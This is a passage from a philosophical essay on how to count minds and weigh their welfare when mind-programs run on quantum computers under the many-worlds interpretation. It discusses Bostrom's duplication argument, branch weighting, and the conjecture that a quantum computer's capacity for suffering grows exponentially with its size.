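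These fractions don't correspond to quantum weights. Bostrom's fraction depends on how independently two copies with the same experience operate. The subjects who read 0 and 1 have different memories, and once nothing mixes their components, they are completely independent whether their weights are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.999 and 0.001. Dividing a quantum component also always divides its weight, but cutting the computer in half gives two minds that can each run on full power.

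The same reasoning applies to a computer that runs the program three times and takes a majority vote to correct errors. If the three runs are independent until a vote at the end, Duplication implies three streams of experience. If the computer votes after every gate, the case is much closer to Bostrom's doubled gates, and there is one stream. If it votes less often than that but more than once, the number depends on whether the program can complete an experience before the next vote. The simple quantum code that stores each logical qubit in three physical ones also compares its copies constantly, so on Bostrom's account it doesn't triple the number of subjects in each component.

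### Branches that differ only outside the mind

Saunders's count and Wallace's worry about counting both include branches that differ in ways the program knows nothing about. Suppose a dust grain on another planet goes left in one branch and right in another, while the program's state is M in both:

|M⟩(|left⟩ + |right⟩)/√2

Does this state contain one subject or two?

Bostrom's test seems to give two minds. If an engineer on that planet sent the program a message only when the grain went left, the program would respond in one branch and continue as before in the other. But linearity makes the test far too easy to pass. Any unread qubit could replace the grain, even one in the state |0⟩, which is also a superposition of |+⟩ and |−⟩, so every program would have extra minds for every qubit in the universe.

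As with the twenty qubits that the program never read, it makes more sense to count a second subject only when the program's own state differs. Two computers on two desks can still have two subjects, because they have separate memories and an operator could examine both. In the state above, there is one memory, and it is in the same state whatever the grain does.

Bostrom's argument from evidence is also much weaker here. He needed identical experiences to count separately so that observers with correct readings would outnumber those with faulty ones. In the many-worlds interpretation, the subjects who see 2.7 degrees can carry far more weight than those who see 3.1, even if each exact experience counts only once across all branches. Expectations should then follow weight rather than number.

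This rule also applies to the operator's ten-position dial. The program is in the same state at positions 1 to 9, so these nine components contain one subject who read a 0, rather than nine. The dial is still useful for working out what to expect.

More strangely, the rule implies that the number of subjects can fall when a program forgets. In the version of Deutsch's experiment where the note reveals what the program read, the reversal restores the program but leaves the note. If enough people read the note, nobody can recombine the two branches, but the program is in state R in both. By the rule, there were two subjects during the run and there is now only one, although the branches are still separate. If someone shows the program the note, there will be two again. Anyone who thinks each branch contains its own complete computer will say that there were two ready programs all along.

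Human brains make the choice harder. Two branches might differ in the positions of some molecules in a person's brain but not in what she thinks or feels. The argument about the distant grain doesn't apply here, because her brain itself differs. If every physical difference in her brain makes another subject, the number of subjects is as indefinite as Wallace's number of branches. If only differences in experience count, there is one subject for each distinct experience, though it may still be vague which experiences are distinct. The mind-program's subjects are easier to count because its thoughts depend only on its logical bits, which stray heat in the chip doesn't change.

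## What the count would mean morally

If a mind-program can suffer, the choice between counting by number and counting by weight could matter a great deal. Suppose the closed machine reads twenty superposed qubits, and every question on its list makes the program miserable for an hour. Counting by number gives 1,048,576 hours of misery, while counting by weight gives one hour, the same as a laptop running the program on a single question.

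### Exponential suffering

Each extra input qubit doubles the first total and leaves the second unchanged. This suggests the alarming conjecture that a quantum computer's capacity for suffering grows exponentially with its size. With 200 qubits there are 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60, components. If 10^21 animals, surely an overestimate, had been alive at every moment of the past four billion years, they would have lived through about 10^38 animal-seconds. If every component contained something that suffered, one second in the machine would contain about 10^22 times as many seconds of suffering as all those animals could have had.

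The argument for the conjecture adds a moral premise to the linearity argument. Each component develops exactly as it would alone, so whatever happens to a subject in that component should matter as much as it would if the component were alone. The argument against the conjecture starts from the preferred-basis problem. The same state can be one term in one basis and 2^200 terms in another, so the total is undefined until something determines the basis. A functionalist can answer that the program's gates determine it, but this answer requires a program complicated enough to be a mind.

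That is a serious problem for small machines. An ordinary computer with 200 bits of memory could barely do long division, and if nothing in any component can suffer, the number of components is irrelevant. Some people think very simple processes inside larger programs might suffer, but even those processes take up memory. If the simplest process that could suffer needed 150 qubits, the remaining 50 could hold an input with about 10^15 possible values, which is a large number but far below 10^60.

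A weaker claim is more plausible. A machine already large enough to run one mind might run many with almost no extra hardware. On the earlier estimate, a human-level program needs about 10^19 logical qubits. Adding 200 input qubits would enlarge the machine by two parts in 10^17 and turn one subject into 10^60, if we count by number. The worry is about machines that nobody knows how to build, and it is no reason to think that today's quantum processors suffer.

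Quantum computers could also produce more experience by being fast. If an algorithm ran the same mind ten times faster, there would be ten times as many experiences an hour, however we count them. But, as in Steane's point about good algorithms, the program might be faster because it skips steps, and some of those steps might have been the mind's thoughts.

The conjecture applies to happiness too. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) recalls the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains so much from resources that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else's interests to it. Under full counting, a quantum computer running 10^60 happy lives would be such a monster. Kent notes that many people want to reject such extreme conclusions while still using utilitarian reasoning in normal cases, but have no agreed way to decide where the extreme cases begin.

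### Weighting each subject's welfare

The usual reply is to multiply the welfare in each component by its weight. The physicist Sean Carroll defends this rule for branches in a 2024 *AMA* episode of his podcast, Mindscape. He imagines a utilitarian who thinks the world contains more good than bad and therefore keeps measuring quantum spins to make as many copies of it as possible. Carroll says that if a world with utility U divides into two branches of equal weight, the total utility afterwards is ½U + ½U = U, so the measurements add no utility.

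For the closed machine, the rule gives each of the 2^n subjects a weight of 1/2^n. Their total weighted welfare is the average across all the questions. This equals the expected welfare from tossing n coins to choose a question and running the program once on a laptop.

A listener asked Carroll why the weight of a branch should reduce the moral value of what happens there if it makes no difference to anyone's experience. Carroll replied that neither weight nor number makes any difference from the inside, while weight matters a great deal from a "God's eye-view." This shows that weight could matter morally without affecting anyone's experience, but it doesn't show why it should. He also pointed out, correctly, that the measurements make nobody happier. However, a utilitarian who values extra happy people doesn't need them to be happier than the people who already exist.

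A better argument appears in the discussion below *Ethics in Many Worlds*, an essay on the moral consequences of branching. One commenter argues that we should weight other people's futures as we weight our own. Suppose the program is about to read a qubit with a weight of 0.9 for 0 and 0.1 for 1, and somebody must choose between two plans:

- After a 1, the program feels ten minutes of pain.
- After a 0, it feels five minutes of pain.

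When it considers its own future, the program should prefer the first plan, since it expects one minute of pain (0.1 × 10) instead of four and a half (0.9 × 5). An operator who counts each subject equally would compare ten minutes with five and choose the second plan, overruling the program for the sake of the subjects it is about to become.

The argument has a gap, because experience can correct our expectations about our own futures but not the weight we give to other people's welfare. If a program ignored weight, its repeated wrong predictions would soon reveal the error. But if an operator gives a stranger's pain too little weight, she will never observe anything that reveals her mistake. Weighting other people's welfare therefore needs a moral premise as well as the success of quantum mechanics. One reasonable premise is that we should treat their futures as we would treat our own.

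Counting low-weight pain for less also doesn't require it to be fainter. The essayist, replying to the commenter, quotes Vaidman's remark that he feels the same "irrespectively of how tiny my measure of existence might be", and finds it strange that equal pains could then matter unequally. The commenter answers that weight generalises counting. Ten people's headaches matter more than one person's without any of them hurting more, and weight would enter the sum the same way the number of people does.

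### Is the computer special?

Another objection to the conjecture is that n qubits can't carry an exponential amount of moral value, because Holevo's bound limits how much anyone can read from them. This inference fails because someone's suffering doesn't depend on whether an outsider can read it.

The comparison with ordinary branching is much more damaging. An engineer can take 200 bits from a quantum random number generator and give them to a laptop. On the many-worlds interpretation, this produces 2^200 groups of branches, and the laptop runs the program on a different input in each group. Counted by number of subjects, these branches contain as much suffering as the closed machine, and a ban on quantum computers would not prevent it. On this view, natural decoherence also multiplies people all the time. A believer in many worlds who counts every component of the closed machine in full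 should also count every branch's copy of an ordinary person in full.

Quantum computers would be more unusual if the quantum state collapses. In GRW, a person's brain almost never stays in a superposition long enough to think, but a protected processor that moves little matter might keep the components of its superposition for a long time. A functionalist who accepts GRW and thinks those components contain minds could say that the processor multiplies subjects while ordinary life doesn't. So the conjecture singles out quantum computers mainly under GRW, but its usual supporters reason from many worlds and reject GRW.

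### A computer filled with random programs

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch describes a machine that raises the same problem without a quantum processor. A quantum randomiser sets every bit of an ordinary but powerful computer's memory to 0 or 1. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible content of the memory then exists in some history, including every program that fits. Some of these programs are people in simulated surroundings, and some of those people are suffering. Deutsch asks whether it is wrong to switch the computer on. Doing so might be "the worst crime ever committed", or merely inadvisable because the suffering histories have so little combined weight, or innocent and trivial.

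Suppose the memory holds a terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits, and a suffering person appears only if a million particular bits come out right. The other bits can take any values, so the number of memory contents that include this person is

2^7,999,999,000,000

Their combined weight, however, is 2^−1,000,000, or about 10^−301,030. Suffering a billion times as bad as ordinary agony would cancel only about thirty of the million bits. If only 500 bits had to be right, the weight would still be about 3 × 10^−151.

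Every memory content has the same tiny weight, including whichever one the operator finds when she looks, so a tiny weight doesn't mean that a history practically doesn't happen. The suffering histories are a tiny part of the total because nearly all random strings are useless as programs, but each of them is as real as hers. Someone who believes in many worlds and calls the act trivial has to say that the suffering happens but counts for very little.

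Counting by number doesn't clearly make randomising the memory a crime either. Random memories also contain people in every state of happiness, so a utilitarian would have to know whether the good lives outweigh the bad. And if the operator fills the memory with zeros instead, stray quantum events still leave a tiny amplitude for almost any other content, so counting every nonzero component would include suffering people there too. Randomising does give those people far more weight, but using that to distinguish the two acts means counting by weight instead of number.

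Measured by weight, switching the computer on is as bad as filling a laptop's memory with coin tosses and running whatever appears, which nobody worries about doing. On the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler, Deutsch defended the general principle that the multiverse and ordinary randomness lead to the same rational decisions, provided that ordinary decision theory is right about nonquantum cases. He and Cowen were discussing whether to step into a Star Trek transporter, so his remark doesn't by itself show how to weigh harm to others.

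Weighting makes the expected totals equal, but the two cases may still differ for someone who isn't a utilitarian. If an operator takes a one-in-a-million risk of hurting a stranger in a single world, she will almost certainly hurt nobody. Under the many-worlds interpretation, she certainly hurts someone, though in a component with a weight of one in a million. A person who thinks it is always wrong to cause pain without consent might accept the small risk but not the certain harm.

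### Why later events would matter more

*Ethics in Many Worlds* applies full counting outside the laboratory. In its toy model, every world splits into two each day, so one world becomes 1,024 after ten days. An impartial person is choosing a treat for a friend, who can have five hours at a spa today or two hours in ten days. Without branching, the five-hour visit is better. With branching and full counting, the later visit is better because it provides 2,048 hours of pleasure in total. On the same count, an hour in the dentist's chair today is better than half an hour in ten days, because the later appointment adds up to 512 hours. Today would be the better choice even if the procedure lasted all day.

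Full counting makes an experience more important the later it comes, whereas economists often discount future benefits. Actual branching is far faster than once a day, so almost any benefit or harm would matter vastly more if it came a second later. Doubt about many worlds does little to change this. Even at one split a day, a year of branching produces 2^365, or about 7.5 × 10^109, copies. Those copies would dominate every calculation even for someone who gave many worlds only a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

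*Ethics in Many Worlds* suggests that these results would not follow if we cared about average welfare instead of the total. That is true only if we average each day separately. The friend's choice doesn't affect how often worlds split, so the number of people on each day is the same either way. A single average over everyone across all the days would therefore rank the two visits as the total does.

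Another reply is that the future copies were there from the beginning, like the threads in a rope that frays at one end. The essay objects that we could say the same of a computer whose wires an engineer might split repeatedly, and that such a computer surely doesn't contain all the resulting minds in advance. Lewis's theory of overlapping people offers a way round this objection. Before the splitting, one stage does the thinking, but it belongs to many lives. If the friend goes to the spa today, all 1,024 later versions will have had five hours there, compared with two if she waits. Adding up lives therefore favours going today, while adding up moments of experience favours waiting.

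A commenter on the essay makes much the same point without relying on Lewis, asking why an experience should matter more because it came after the split when equally many people will look back on it. This is a good question for anyone who thinks welfare belongs to whole lives, but it has less force for a utilitarian who cares about pleasure and pain themselves, since only one subject is in the spa today. To accept the commenter's point, she would also have to explain why one person's five hours should count 1,024 times because of something that happens later.

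Weighting deals with the problem more directly. After ten days each version has a weight of 1/1,024, so the later visit is worth two hours in total and today's is worth five. A philosopher of physics told the essay's author that the strange conclusion probably depends on being able to count branches, and that a constant total weight would restore ordinary judgments. The author wasn't fully convinced, because value needn't be conserved as mass is. A simulated brain made of lead isn't worth more than the same brain made of something lighter. That is right, but the case for weighting can rest on treating other people's futures like our own, without treating welfare as a substance.

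A second philosopher took the conclusion to refute many worlds, and the author remarks in the discussion that one could equally take it to refute utilitarian totals. It would be sensible to give up the unweighted sum before giving up either.

### Ignoring copies and weighting branches

One might try to avoid the problem by adopting what Bostrom calls Unification, the view that an exact duplicate of an experience adds no further experience. One reason to hold this view is that the number of physical copies can seem ill-defined, as with a computer that has thick wires. If copies don't count, running the same happy or painful program twice makes the world no better or worse than running it once.

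But this seems to conflict with the argument for weighting, which used the operator's ten-position dial. That argument relied on nine equal components in which the program had read a 0, but the program's state is the same in all nine. If they count as one subject, the ratio is no longer 9 to 1, and the argument no longer gives a reason to expect a 0. People who dismiss duplicate experiences may therefore be dismissing what explains the probabilities physicists observe.

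Deutsch has held that the universes in a collection start out identical, and that a result's weight is the share of them in which it occurs. The conflict is sharpest on this view, because weighting a result then means measuring how many copies of it there are. On other versions of many worlds, a single subject can have a weight of 0.9, and we can merge the nine identical subjects by adding up their weights.

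The program still needs a reason to be indifferent between the ten dial positions, and reading the dial could provide one. There would then be ten different memories with equal weights, nine of which include having read a 0, so none of the ten subjects would be a duplicate. If learning where the dial points shouldn't change what the program believes about its earlier reading, the probability that it had read a 0 was already 9/10 before it looked at the dial. A branch counter can reject that assumption, but the argument no longer depends on counting identical experiences separately.

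A believer in many worlds who counts identical experiences only once especially needs to weight them. Suppose an operator can give a painful experience a weight of 0.99 or 0.01. The experience occurs either way, so if it counts once regardless of weight, she has no reason to prefer 0.01. On that view, almost nothing she did would matter, because nearly every possible experience has some amplitude somewhere.

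Ignoring copies doesn't block the exponential conjecture either, because the subjects in the closed machine aren't duplicates. They have read different questions and remember different things. A superposition makes it easy to produce different lives, whereas an ordinary computer makes it easy to produce exact copies. For ordinary computers, Kent points out that scanning one brain and running it N times would probably take far fewer resources than scanning N brains, so we would need to know whether N identical lives are worth as much as N different ones.

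Work on the moral claims of digital minds contains little discussion of that difference, because it has mostly been about programs on ordinary hardware. Kent's definition of a computer includes one that processes quantum information, but the duplicate lives in his thought experiment run on separate computers or one after another on the same computer. He gives each life the same fixed string of random numbers so that the lives are all identical. When a program reads superposed qubits instead, each component of the superposition gets a different string, and the lives diverge from there.
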